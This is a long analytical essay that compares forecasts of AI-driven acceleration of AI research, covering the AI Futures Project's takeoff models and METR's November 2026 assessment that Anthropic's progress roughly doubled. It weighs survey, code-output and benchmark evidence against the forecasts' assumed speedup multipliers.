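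The defence is a good reason to write the guesses down, but not to trust the median of about a year, because making a guess explicit doesn't make it more accurate. Some of the inputs could be improved without waiting for an SC. In early 2024, Lifland wrote a model that simulates a pool of possible experiments, including how long each takes to implement and how valuable it is. AI companies' records could provide some of those numbers, but Kokotajlo and Lifland say they never found time to develop the idea.

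### Positions after METR's November 2026 report

The AI Futures Project's corrections didn't bring its numbers steadily closer to the truth. The group said its replacement model gave later dates for full coding automation in significant part because it used smaller assumed speedups from AI before that point. In its delayed update for the second quarter of 2026, the group reported that its timelines had hardly changed and that better modelling and evidence had made it somewhat more confident.

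Then METR, with access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from these figures that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the AI 2027 story. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, with Kokotajlo's inputs, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

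All of them now expect an SAR in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They put the chance of a TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. But they could not firmly explain why their model had been wrong, and their different methods of extrapolating from the new evidence gave dates for an SAR from February 2027 to mid-2028. The report brought their dates much closer to those of the original story, but it also gave critics a clear example of carefully revised inputs that proved badly wrong within three months.

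Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the revision but put the probability of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default outcome instead of a possibility. He also thought much of the revision should have come months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their internal progress. He was cautious because small differences in how fast exponential progress accelerates lead to very different dates, which is also true in the simulation.

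Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer but became less comfortable with that position after more thought. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. Many people who expect superintelligence to take a long time already accept that AI will automate AI research. They doubt the next step, from SAR to TED-AI, because they think it depends on things like collecting data in other fields. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but doesn't claim to have settled the question, and argues that METR's report should not change the mind of anyone who believes the bottleneck exists.

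*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) distinguishes the direction of AI progress from its speed and scale. METR's report is strong evidence about direction, because AI is already speeding up the research that improves it. The report also bears on the speed of the early steps, but it doesn't test the estimate of 95 human years from SIAR to ASI, the number of jumps, or the multipliers of 250 and 2,000.

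The report may still bear indirectly on those numbers, since Lifland and his colleagues treat fast progress towards an SC as evidence of a fast takeoff after it. By that reasoning, METR's result should shorten the expected time from SC to SAR, and perhaps from SAR to SIAR. The argument is weaker for the last step because, however fast AI research is going, AIs would still have to master fields where results come slowly and few people keep good records.

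## Measured speedups set against the assumed multipliers

METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, while the forecast assumes a multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder (SC). These numbers aren't directly comparable because they measure different things.

Four quantities are easy to confuse. Coding uplift is how many times more productive AI makes engineers at coding alone. Labour uplift is the same measure for everything researchers do, including reading, planning and meetings. The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI software improves. Overall acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities advance when hardware improvements are included. The same AI could produce a coding uplift of 8 and an overall acceleration of 1.4.

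A speedup in coding produces a smaller speedup in overall AI progress because faster coding doesn't speed up the rest of a researcher's job, faster researchers still share the same chips, and better software doesn't make new chips arrive sooner.

If coding takes half of researchers' time, labour uplift is the square root of coding uplift, as in METR's Cobb–Douglas calculation. For the step from labour to software, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. On fixed compute, a labour uplift of 4 therefore makes software progress 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times faster. The last step uses the forecast's own assumption that software accounts for half of progress:

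overall acceleration = 0.5 × progress multiplier + 0.5

| Coding uplift | Labour uplift | Progress multiplier (software) | Overall acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| – | 4.9 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| – | 7.4 | 3 | 2 |
| – | 19 | 5 | 3 |
| – | 350 | 25 | 13 |

The lower rows have no coding figure because a labour uplift that large would almost certainly need AI to help with more than code.

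An overall acceleration of 1.7 thus corresponds to a progress multiplier of about 2.4, and the SC's multiplier of 5 corresponds to an overall acceleration of 3. These conversions are rough. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that software progress must be 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. A factor of 3 matches the half-and-half rule, but a factor of 2.5 implies that software accounts for two thirds of progress. In that case, an overall acceleration of 1.7 would need a multiplier of only about 2.

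### Trials with software developers

METR ran a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when AI tools were allowed, yet the developers believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%.

The models in that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI today. The developers' misjudgement, by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 ÷ 0.80), is more relevant because much of the later evidence consists of people's estimates of their own productivity.

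METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) uses newer data to estimate how much AI speeds up developers, with estimates ranging from 1.04 to 1.2. METR thinks these are too low, because developers who found AI most useful were less willing to join an experiment that made them do some tasks without it. This problem makes such trials harder to run as AI improves.

Both experiments measured how long outside developers took to do coding tasks. They are evidence about coding uplift, not about the pace of research at a company with unreleased models and far more computing power to run them.

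### What Anthropic's staff report

Staff at Anthropic give much higher figures. When it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, heavy users among the staff reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean of over 3x. In *wunan's shortform*, wunan cited METR's trial as a reason to suspect that these self-reports were inflated. In April 2026, when the newest model was Claude Mythos Preview, the geometric mean of the staff's answers was 4x.

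It isn't clear what they meant by 4. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt discusses the survey and offers a literal reading, under which Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI help or to give it all up and have its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour, at everything from coding to meetings. He thought an uplift of that size very unlikely, and privately put the labour uplift at about 1.7.

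If the staff's figure of 4 is the uplift to all labour, it converts to overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. If they were thinking mainly of coding, it converts to 1.2 times, about the same as Greenblatt's labour uplift of 1.7 implies. Both results are consistent with Anthropic's statement at the time that AI was well short of doubling its overall pace of progress.

METR had already criticised an earlier survey of this kind, which Anthropic cited in its February 2026 risk report. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, the framing was poor, and previous research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model was very low, but partly because of other evidence,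 including its own tests.

If employees always overestimate the uplift by the same factor, surveys can still show whether it is growing. Cotra reports that Anthropic's staff now informally estimate a multiplier of about 12. Dividing that by 1.5, the overestimation factor from the 2025 trial, would give 8. But nobody knows whether Anthropic's staff overestimate by a similar factor, or whether their errors have grown along with enthusiasm for the models.

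### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic also has records that don't rely on anyone's impressions. Its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024, according to a figure the company published with *When AI builds itself*, its essay on recursive self-improvement.

The square-root rule turns this into a labour uplift of 2.8. The rule assumes that other work can replace coding to a particular degree, but the result hardly depends on that assumption. The table uses the same formula economists use for labour and compute, but here σ measures how easily coding and other research work can replace each other. It assumes that researchers divide their time as productively as possible.

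| σ between coding and other work | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

If more code is of little use without more of everything else, researchers will spend less time coding, so AI must have sped up coding enormously for them to produce eight times as much code. If code can replace other work, they will code nearly all day, and a smaller speedup is enough. The two effects almost cancel out. Data on how Anthropic's researchers spend their time would show which case is more accurate.

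The argument is much weaker if the new code is worth less than the old. AI tends to write longer code for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.8 would reduce the rise from eightfold to 4.4-fold and the labour uplift to 2.1.

People also write code they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as extra tests and small conveniences. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and half of it has little value, the eightfold rise shrinks to 2.7-fold and the labour uplift to 1.6. Some of the remaining code is for Anthropic's customer products, which bring in revenue but don't improve the next model.

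Longer code probably can't explain most of the increase. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and the newer models don't seem to write much longer code than the older ones. Low-value code is harder to rule out, because people produce more of it as code gets easier to write.

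Evidence from other companies also suggests caution. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 300 million work events at 718 firms, comparing firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding became more productive, but the amount of software the firms produced didn't increase as much. With AI agents, reviewing code took longer, and more changes needed revision. Anthropic may have eased the review bottleneck by having AI review code as well, but an increase in code still doesn't mean an equal increase in finished work.

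A labour uplift of 2.8 gives a progress multiplier of 1.8 and an overall acceleration of 1.4. With an uplift of 1.6, the overall acceleration is 1.15. Both calculations include only AI's help with coding, so they could be too low for a model that also suggests ideas and interprets results.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

More code and more agent use matter to the forecast only if they lead to better models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) makes a similar distinction, listing agent use among the inputs to research, and experiments and scores on a capabilities index among its outputs. METR's November 2026 report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, starts from the output that matters most, the rate at which the models improve.

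Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent just over eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

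The access went well beyond what outsiders usually get. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as "employee-like". It included benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of AI speedups, and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). However, METR couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

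METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It called the estimate highly uncertain and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

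METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration came from AI, again with substantial uncertainty. It thought other causes had probably played a part when progress first sped up in late 2025. According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

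Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, says the redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration. Mowshowitz says they also cover METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

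METR could still disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Both make the public version less likely to misrepresent METR's view. The hidden evidence still isn't decisive, because according to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine them.

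Anthropic's internal estimate was close to METR's. In a document released to the public in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

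The similar figures are some reassurance, but METR used Anthropic's data and Anthropic's version of the index, so they don't amount to independent confirmation.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

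A third possibility is that Anthropic's speedup was a one-off gain that OpenAI had already made a year earlier. After METR's report, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models had begun improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. That was when reasoning models arrived, which companies train with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models didn't roughly double until late 2025. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's speedup, because agents weren't good enough yet, so agents may not explain Anthropic's either.

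Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports part of this account. Progress accelerated on three of its four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which made a one-off jump and then improved 2 to 3 times as fast as other models. Reasoning models are a serious alternative to METR's explanation because they can double the pace of progress without help from AI agents. This alternative fits the timing of Anthropic's acceleration less well, because Anthropic had released reasoning models well before late 2025, so the argument depends on when it began training them on a large scale.

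If Anthropic has just caught up on reasoning training, its scores should keep rising at the new rate, whereas they should rise faster and faster if AI is doing more and more of the research.

The chart of AECI scores could reflect another one-off gain. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew it and found that the data fit quite well with a jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. That jump could come from a larger model instead of faster research. Mowshowitz accepts that a jump alone could explain the public models' scores, but says the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

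Tadepalli's objection concerns the compute that researchers use for experiments. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more chips, because each researcher has more ideas to test. In Greenblatt's model, tripling the speed of software progress takes a labour uplift of 7.4 if experiment compute stays on its old path, but only 3 if the company also triples experiment compute relative to that path. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

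The takeoff forecast's progress multiplier compares a company with and without AI on practically the same compute. Any gain from extra chips therefore has to be removed before comparing METR's result with a multiplier of 5, even if the company bought the chips to make use of AI. How much to remove depends on how far Anthropic's experiment compute departed from its earlier trend.

### From a doubling to 1.7 and five months ahead

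Lifland and colleagues conclude from METR's report that AI is speeding up Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times. Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI gives about that number. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, the result is 2^0.8, or 1.74. Taking 80% of the extra speed instead gives 1.8, and starting from the index's 1.9 gives about 1.7 by either method. The way of dividing the credit therefore matters little. The two inputs matter much more:

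| Reading of the evidence | Pace relative to the past | Part due to AI | Implied progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of METR's range | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Half of the acceleration due to AI | 2 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| A jump, then dprkay's steeper slope | 1.63 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| AI Futures Project's reading | 2 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| High end of METR's range | 3 | 2.4 | 3.8 |

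All rows except the third attribute 80% of the acceleration to AI, and all of them assume that software accounts for half of progress.

Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up overall progress 1.7 times is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive. In the conversion used here, employees who are 1.7 times as productive speed up overall progress by only about 17%. Speeding it up 1.7 times would require them to be about 5 times as productive.

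They call the result five months ahead of *AI 2027* because they estimate that the story's AI doesn't speed up overall progress that much until about April 2027, the month after OpenBrain gets its SC. But the multipliers published with the story rise from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027, and a steady rise would pass 2.4 in about September 2026. By that measure, Anthropic is roughly on the story's schedule, or slightly behind it.

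The numbers may disagree because they use different baselines. METR compares Anthropic's pace with Anthropic's own past pace, while the story's multiplier is relative to unaided researchers who face the same, harder problems as OpenBrain. If those researchers could manage only 60% of the historical pace, the story's multiplier of 4 in March 2027 would amount to 2.4 times the historical pace in software, and to an overall acceleration of 1.7. That would reproduce the five-month lead, but a fall to 60% is a large drop to assume. The AI Futures Project has also lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of the story, which could move the matching date later.

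Either way, this is a large change from the project's earlier grading. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress at about 65% of the story's pace, but AI's speedup of research at only 17% of the predicted value. Part of the change reflects real progress, since Lifland and colleagues also consider an AI speedup of only 1.2 for May 2026. But METR's report also gave them new evidence, so some of the apparent leap could come from correcting earlier underestimates.

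The baseline problem also affects the comparison with the forecast's multiplier of 5. Cotra argues that keeping up a faster pace takes more and more labour, because good ideas run out sooner. A labour uplift of 4 to 9 might have been enough to double progress at first, but after months at that pace, sustaining it may take an uplift of about 10. If labour and compute matter equally, as Cotra assumes, an uplift of 10 gives a progress multiplier of √10, or about 3.2. In the forecast's terms, today's multiplier could therefore be noticeably higher than 2.4.

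Cotra notes that 10 is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff report. The agreement is encouraging, but the 10 depends on a wide range of assumptions, and METR's criticism of the surveys applies to the 12.

### What this implies for multipliers of 5, 25 and above

These measurements make a multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder (SC) more plausible than it was in April 2025, when Kokotajlo and Lifland had only their own guesses about how much abundant coding would help. If AIs that fall short of an SC already make software progress 2 to 3 times as fast, a multiplier of 5 for an SC is a modest extrapolation.

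The evidence still doesn't confirm the multiplier of 5, because today's AIs have a different mix of abilities from those in the forecast. The forecast's typical SC is superhuman at coding, but people still choose the experiments. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments better than human experts did. Some of Anthropic's acceleration may therefore come from research taste, which in the forecast mostly comes at later milestones. A company could reach a multiplier of 5 before it had an SC, or an SC could add less than forecast because AI had already made many of the easier gains.

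A multiplier of 25 for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is a much larger extrapolation. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and an SAR also has to decide what is worth studying. The measured speedup also doesn't establish how far labour can replace compute, which largely determines whether 25 is possible. If the labour uplift at Anthropic is about 10, the earlier formula with equal weights gives a speedup of 1.8 when σ between labour and compute is 0.5, and 3.2 when it is 1. Both are within the range of 1.5 to 3.8 that METR's result allows. But with the 900 times as much labour that SARs provide, the speedup is only 2 when σ is 0.5 and 30 when it is 1. SARs would therefore add almost nothing to what AI does today if σ is 0.5, unless they also had better taste, while their labour alone would be enough for a multiplier of 25 if σ is 1.

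Anthropic also gained many more chips during the period METR studied, while the forecast holds the number of chips fixed. The lack of obvious bottlenecks over the next year at a growing company is therefore only weak evidence about research with a fixed number of chips.

No measurements exist to compare with the multipliers of 250 and 2,000. A doubling at Anthropic makes it more likely that a company will get far enough to test them, but it doesn't show whether a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) would eventually speed up research 50 times or 250 times.

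It would also be hard to measure such multipliers in time with METR's method. AECI scores now rise by 29 points a year by dprkay's reading of the chart, so the earlier rate was about 15. If each point represents the same proportional gain in capability, an SC's multiplier of 5 would mean about 46 points a year, and an SAR's multiplier of 25 would mean about 200, or nearly 4 a week. Benchmarks would have to become harder just as quickly for the index to keep working. METR also used about a year of model scores to estimate the present slope, and its interval still runs from 1.5 to 2.8, whereas the forecast's median time from an SAR to an SIAR is less than four months.

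## The authors' replacement model

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, simulates a company's research continuously instead of estimating how many years people would need to get from one milestone to the next. The simulation reaches a milestone when its AI becomes good enough to meet the milestone's definition. It also calculates how much AI speeds up research at any moment, so the multipliers of 5, 25, 250 and 2,000 are no longer inputs.

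The model uses the same equations across three stages. The first, in which AI takes over coding, ends at the automated coder (AC) milestone. In the second, AI's research taste catches up with the best human's, which makes it a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). In the third, AIs improve themselves without human researchers.

An SAR is easier to reach in this model than in the 2025 forecast. It has to match what a company's researchers would achieve if they were all as good as the best one, but it no longer has to be 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous as well. An AC is likewise weaker than a superhuman coder (SC), so a takeoff measured from an AC starts earlier and lasts longer than one measured from an SC.

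### Once round the loop

A company's research effort is its research taste multiplied by its experiment throughput, which is how many experiments it can implement and run in a given time. If the company runs as many experiments as before but learns twice as much from each, its research effort doubles.

Throughput depends on coding labour and experiment compute. The model combines them with a constant-elasticity formula. The elasticity of substitution (σ) is about 0.87, so the two inputs are mild complements. Each input also has diminishing returns. For example, having 100 times as many coders has about the same effect as having the same number work 10 times faster, and 10 times as many chips count as only about 4.5 times as many.

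Research effort accumulates into a research stock, the total research done so far. A larger stock means better algorithms and therefore higher software efficiency. The number β (beta) is how many orders of magnitude the stock must grow for software efficiency to grow by one order of magnitude, or tenfold. Its typical value is 0.315, so the company has to roughly double its research stock (10^0.315 ≈ 2.1) to make its software 10 times as efficient.

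Effective compute is software efficiency multiplied by training compute, and it determines how capable the next AI is, including its taste. M is how many orders of magnitude of research effort the company gains, because its AI has better taste, for each order of magnitude of software efficiency. Its typical value is 0.248, so a tenfold gain in efficiency produces an AI with about 1.8 times the taste (10^0.248 ≈ 1.8), and the loop starts again with about 1.8 times the research effort.

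M depends on survey answers about how much researchers differ in taste and on an estimate of how fast AIs move through the human range. The model assumes taste is lognormal and that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations above the median, has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. On that scale, an M of 0.248 means each tenfold gain in efficiency moves an AI up by about 1.35 standard deviations.

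The model extends this scale far beyond any human. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) has to be three times as far above the median as the best researcher. If the best researcher is at the 99.9th percentile, an SIAR is 9.3 standard deviations above the median and has about 51 times the median researcher's taste. To explain this level, the AI Futures Project imagines drawing researchers from endless parallel Earths. On a normal curve, only about one in 10^20 would be that good. Nobody can check whether an AI that improved steadily through the human range would keep improving at the same rate that far beyond it.

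### When the loop accelerates

Each improvement makes the AI better at research, but the next one takes more work. Progress speeds up if the AI's research ability grows faster than the work needed for each improvement.

Suppose the first tenfold gain in software efficiency takes 12 units of research effort, and the company averages one unit a month. With a β of 0.30, each further tenfold gain takes twice as much effort as the last. The table shows how long each gain takes for three values of M, with chips and coding held fixed.

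| Tenfold gain in efficiency | Work needed | Taste grows 1.5-fold per gain (M = 0.18) | Taste doubles (M = 0.30) | Taste triples (M = 0.48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 units | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 24 units | 16 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| Third | 48 units | 21 months | 12 months | 5 months |
| Fourth | 96 units | 28 months | 12 months | 4 months |

When M equals β, taste grows as fast as the work, and every gain takes a year. When M is larger, each gain takes less time than the last. In the last column, infinitely many gains would fit into three years, so the full model also includes an upper limit on intelligence.

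The AI Futures Project calls this acceleration a "taste-only singularity" because it needs no new chips and no further improvement in coding. Each doubling of AI's speedup of research takes this many times as long as the one before:

ratio = 2^(β/M − 1)

This rule for diminishing returns is the same as the 2025 forecast's, except that M/β replaces *r*, the returns to research effort. The newer model splits *r* into how quickly ideas get harder to find and how quickly better software improves the researcher. Both parts are still uncertain, but people can at least try to measure them, as Jaffe and Sherburn did for taste.

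### A slower typical case

With the 2025 forecast's typical inputs, each doubling of the speedup took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the newer model's median case, each doubling takes about 1.2 times as long as the last (2^(0.315/0.248 − 1)). Taste alone then keeps improving AI's research ability, but at a slowing pace, so it doesn't cause an explosion.

In the 2025 forecast, the progress multiplier rises 80-fold between SAR and artificial superintelligence (ASI), from 25 to 2,000. With a first doubling of two months, the whole rise would take six months if each later doubling took 0.7 times as long as the one before it, but nearly 22 months if each took 1.2 times as long.

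The AI Futures Project attributes most of this change to how quickly AIs' taste improves. It had already estimated the gap between the best and median researchers in 2025, and it considers its new estimate of β fairly aggressive. With β at 0.315, a ratio of 0.7 would require an M of about 0.63, meaning each tenfold gain in efficiency would make taste 4.3 times better instead of 1.8 times. The 2025 forecast's guess about human-only years implied something close to this assumption, though the forecast never stated it.

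Taste alone produces accelerating progress in 38% of the newer model's simulations, and in 17% the acceleration is at least as strong as in the 2025 forecast. Among simulations in which an SC arrives in 2027, the 17% rises to 35%. This is because some inputs make AI help more both before and after an SC arrives, and because the forecasters assumed that fast progress in coding tends to come with fast progress in taste.

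Kokotajlo isn't sure that an early start should imply a fast takeoff. If full automation comes late, companies will have built up vast amounts of compute, and the first methods that work may use it very inefficiently. AIs could then quickly find ways to use it much more efficiently, which would make a late takeoff extremely fast. The model omits this possibility, and no measurements so far rule it out.

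### What growing compute changes

The 2025 forecast produced many takeoffs of a few months and many that lasted decades or never finished. The newer model gives less probability to both extremes. It still gives a 38% chance that the time from SC to ASI is as short as the old median. (The match with the 38% of simulations that accelerate through taste alone is a coincidence.)

Growing compute mainly helps the slow simulations. In the median case, each tenfold gain in software efficiency takes about 17% longer than the last if the number of chips stays fixed. Once coding is so plentiful that only chips limit experiments, a company can cancel this slowdown by increasing its experiment compute by about 27% from one tenfold gain to the next. That increase takes about two months if compute grows fourfold a year, or four months if it doubles each year.

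So even when M is a little below β, progress can speed up for a while. With compute growing fourfold a year, it would keep speeding up until a tenfold gain took about two months, then hold steady near that pace. With a fixed supply of chips, the same company would slow down from the start. This rough calculation leaves out limits on coding and intelligence, but it explains how the newer model can reach ASI in a few years without a taste-only singularity.

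Growing compute has much less effect on the fastest takeoffs, which end before a company can add many chips. The AI Futures Project thinks growing compute is the main reason the results are less extreme, though it based this on what it calls a shallow investigation. But adding chips can't slow a simulated takeoff, so the lower chance of a very fast takeoff must come from other changes. The obvious candidate is the lower estimate of how fast taste improves.

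The takeoff's start date also matters more than it did in 2025, because compute grows more slowly in the model's later years. In one trial of the interactive version, slowing only the improvement in coding ability delayed the AC to 2040. The time from AC to ASI also rose from 2.7 years to more than four, because the takeoff began when new chips were arriving more slowly.

### From the model's output to a forecast

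With Lifland's inputs, the model's median time from AC to ASI was about five years. After considering what the model left out, Lifland put his own median forecast at two years, and Kokotajlo put his at a year and a half.

| Time from AC to ASI | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |

Lifland's main reason for the change was that AI would also speed up chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. These take longer to respond than software, but he thought a year might be enough for them to make a substantial difference. His adjustment therefore affects takeoffs of one to three years much more than takeoffs of a few months. He expected that correcting the model's unknown mistakes would make the predicted takeoff slower, but he gave more weight to the reasons for a faster one.

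Adjusting for a known omission is sensible, but this adjustment cuts the median by more than half, and nothing in the simulation supports a cut of that size. The two-year figure is therefore largely an intuitive judgement, like the human-only times that the model replaced. The adjusted forecast also leaves a 40% chance that the takeoff lasts more than three years.

Kokotajlo trusted the model's prediction of when the takeoff would begin more than its prediction of how fast the takeoff would be. In December 2025, he didn't expect much evidence about the takeoff over the next year, and he thought disagreements about how to model it mattered more than finding better values for the model's inputs.

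### Small changes to the taste estimates

In August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added coding uplift and AI revenue as ways to estimate when an automated coder (AC) would arrive. Those changes affect when the takeoff starts. The takeoff's length depends more on the estimates of research taste, which Lifland raised slightly that month, and on the time needed to retrain models, which the group began to include.

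The small changes to taste matter because M was already close to β. The next table keeps β at 0.315 and assumes M changes in proportion to the newer taste estimates. It shows the effect of those estimates alone and is not output from the August model.

| Taste estimates | Approximate M | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 0.25 | 1.21 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 0.29 | 1.07 |
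| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 0.38 | 0.89 |

Lifland's revision removes most of the slowdown, and Kokotajlo's estimates turn it into an acceleration. Raising M only 27% above its December value is enough to produce an acceleration. Because the inputs are so uncertain, the presence or absence of a taste-only singularity in the median simulation is weak evidence about whether a real company would have one.

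### The November 2026 forecasts

In August, the model assigned a probability of less than 4% to the 1.7-fold speedup that Lifland and colleagues later inferred from METR's report on Anthropic.

They kept the model and its ranges of inputs but discarded the simulations that didn't match METR's estimate. In the remaining simulations, the median date for an SAR is February 2027, and the typical simulation has an AI with a median researcher's taste by September 2026. With Kokotajlo's December 2025 inputs, the model's date for that level of taste was about May 2030.

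The dates are later if the simulations must also have a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026. Simulations that reach 1.7 in November usually grow faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months, so the extra condition selects those with slower growth.

Lifland and colleagues compared the filtered result with simpler calculations:

| Method | Predicted date for an SAR |
|---|---|
| Simulations filtered to match a speedup of 1.7 | February 2027 |
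| Taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| AI's speedup of software research per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how many of Anthropic's research tasks AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Exponential trend in self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

The taste calculation gives July or September, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in its inputs. Like the trends in automated tasks and labour uplift, it leaves out further speedup as AI takes over more research, so its dates could be too late. But the self-reports may be too high.

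These simpler methods don't depend on whether M is above β, so their dates somewhat support an early SAR even if the model is wrong. But they rely heavily on evidence from one company over a short period, so an unusual year at Anthropic could skew several of their dates in the same way.

### How much the filtered result can show

Filtering works well when the measurement is reliable and the model is roughly right. Here, METR's estimate is very uncertain, and the remaining simulations come from a part of the model's range that its creators had thought unlikely.

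Suppose METR had a 50% chance of reporting a doubling if AI's true speedup were at least 1.7, and a 10% chance if it were smaller. The model gives a 4% chance of a speedup that large, and METR's report would raise this to only about 17%. Someone who fully trusted the model should therefore conclude that METR's figure was probably too high. Trusting METR's figure instead would be a reason to doubt the model, including the simulations that pass the filter.

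Lifland and his colleagues trust the observation more, which is reasonable because METR had far better evidence about Anthropic than they had when they chose their inputs. But this choice also makes the February date less convincing than the later dates from the simpler methods. If Tadepalli is right that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once extra experiment compute is counted, a filter set at 1.7 selects the wrong simulations.

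### Why the model may have been wrong

Lifland and colleagues considered different inputs and changes to the model's structure, but called their analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. One of their top candidates concerns coding by AIs that are not quite ACs.

The way the model handles partial automation suggests how an error could arise there. It divides coding into many tasks and assumes that doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another. If AI did half of the tasks at practically no cost and the human coders moved to the other half, coding output would rise 2.8-fold. It would rise 32-fold with 90% of the tasks automated, and 1,000-fold with 99%. The model takes roughly the square root of this output to get the speed of coding, which would rise 1.7-fold, 5.6-fold and 32-fold in the three cases.

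Most of the speedup therefore comes when AI automates the last few tasks. If the tasks AI can't yet do delay real projects less than the model assumes, or if engineers can reorganise their work around them, AI will speed up research noticeably before it becomes an AC.

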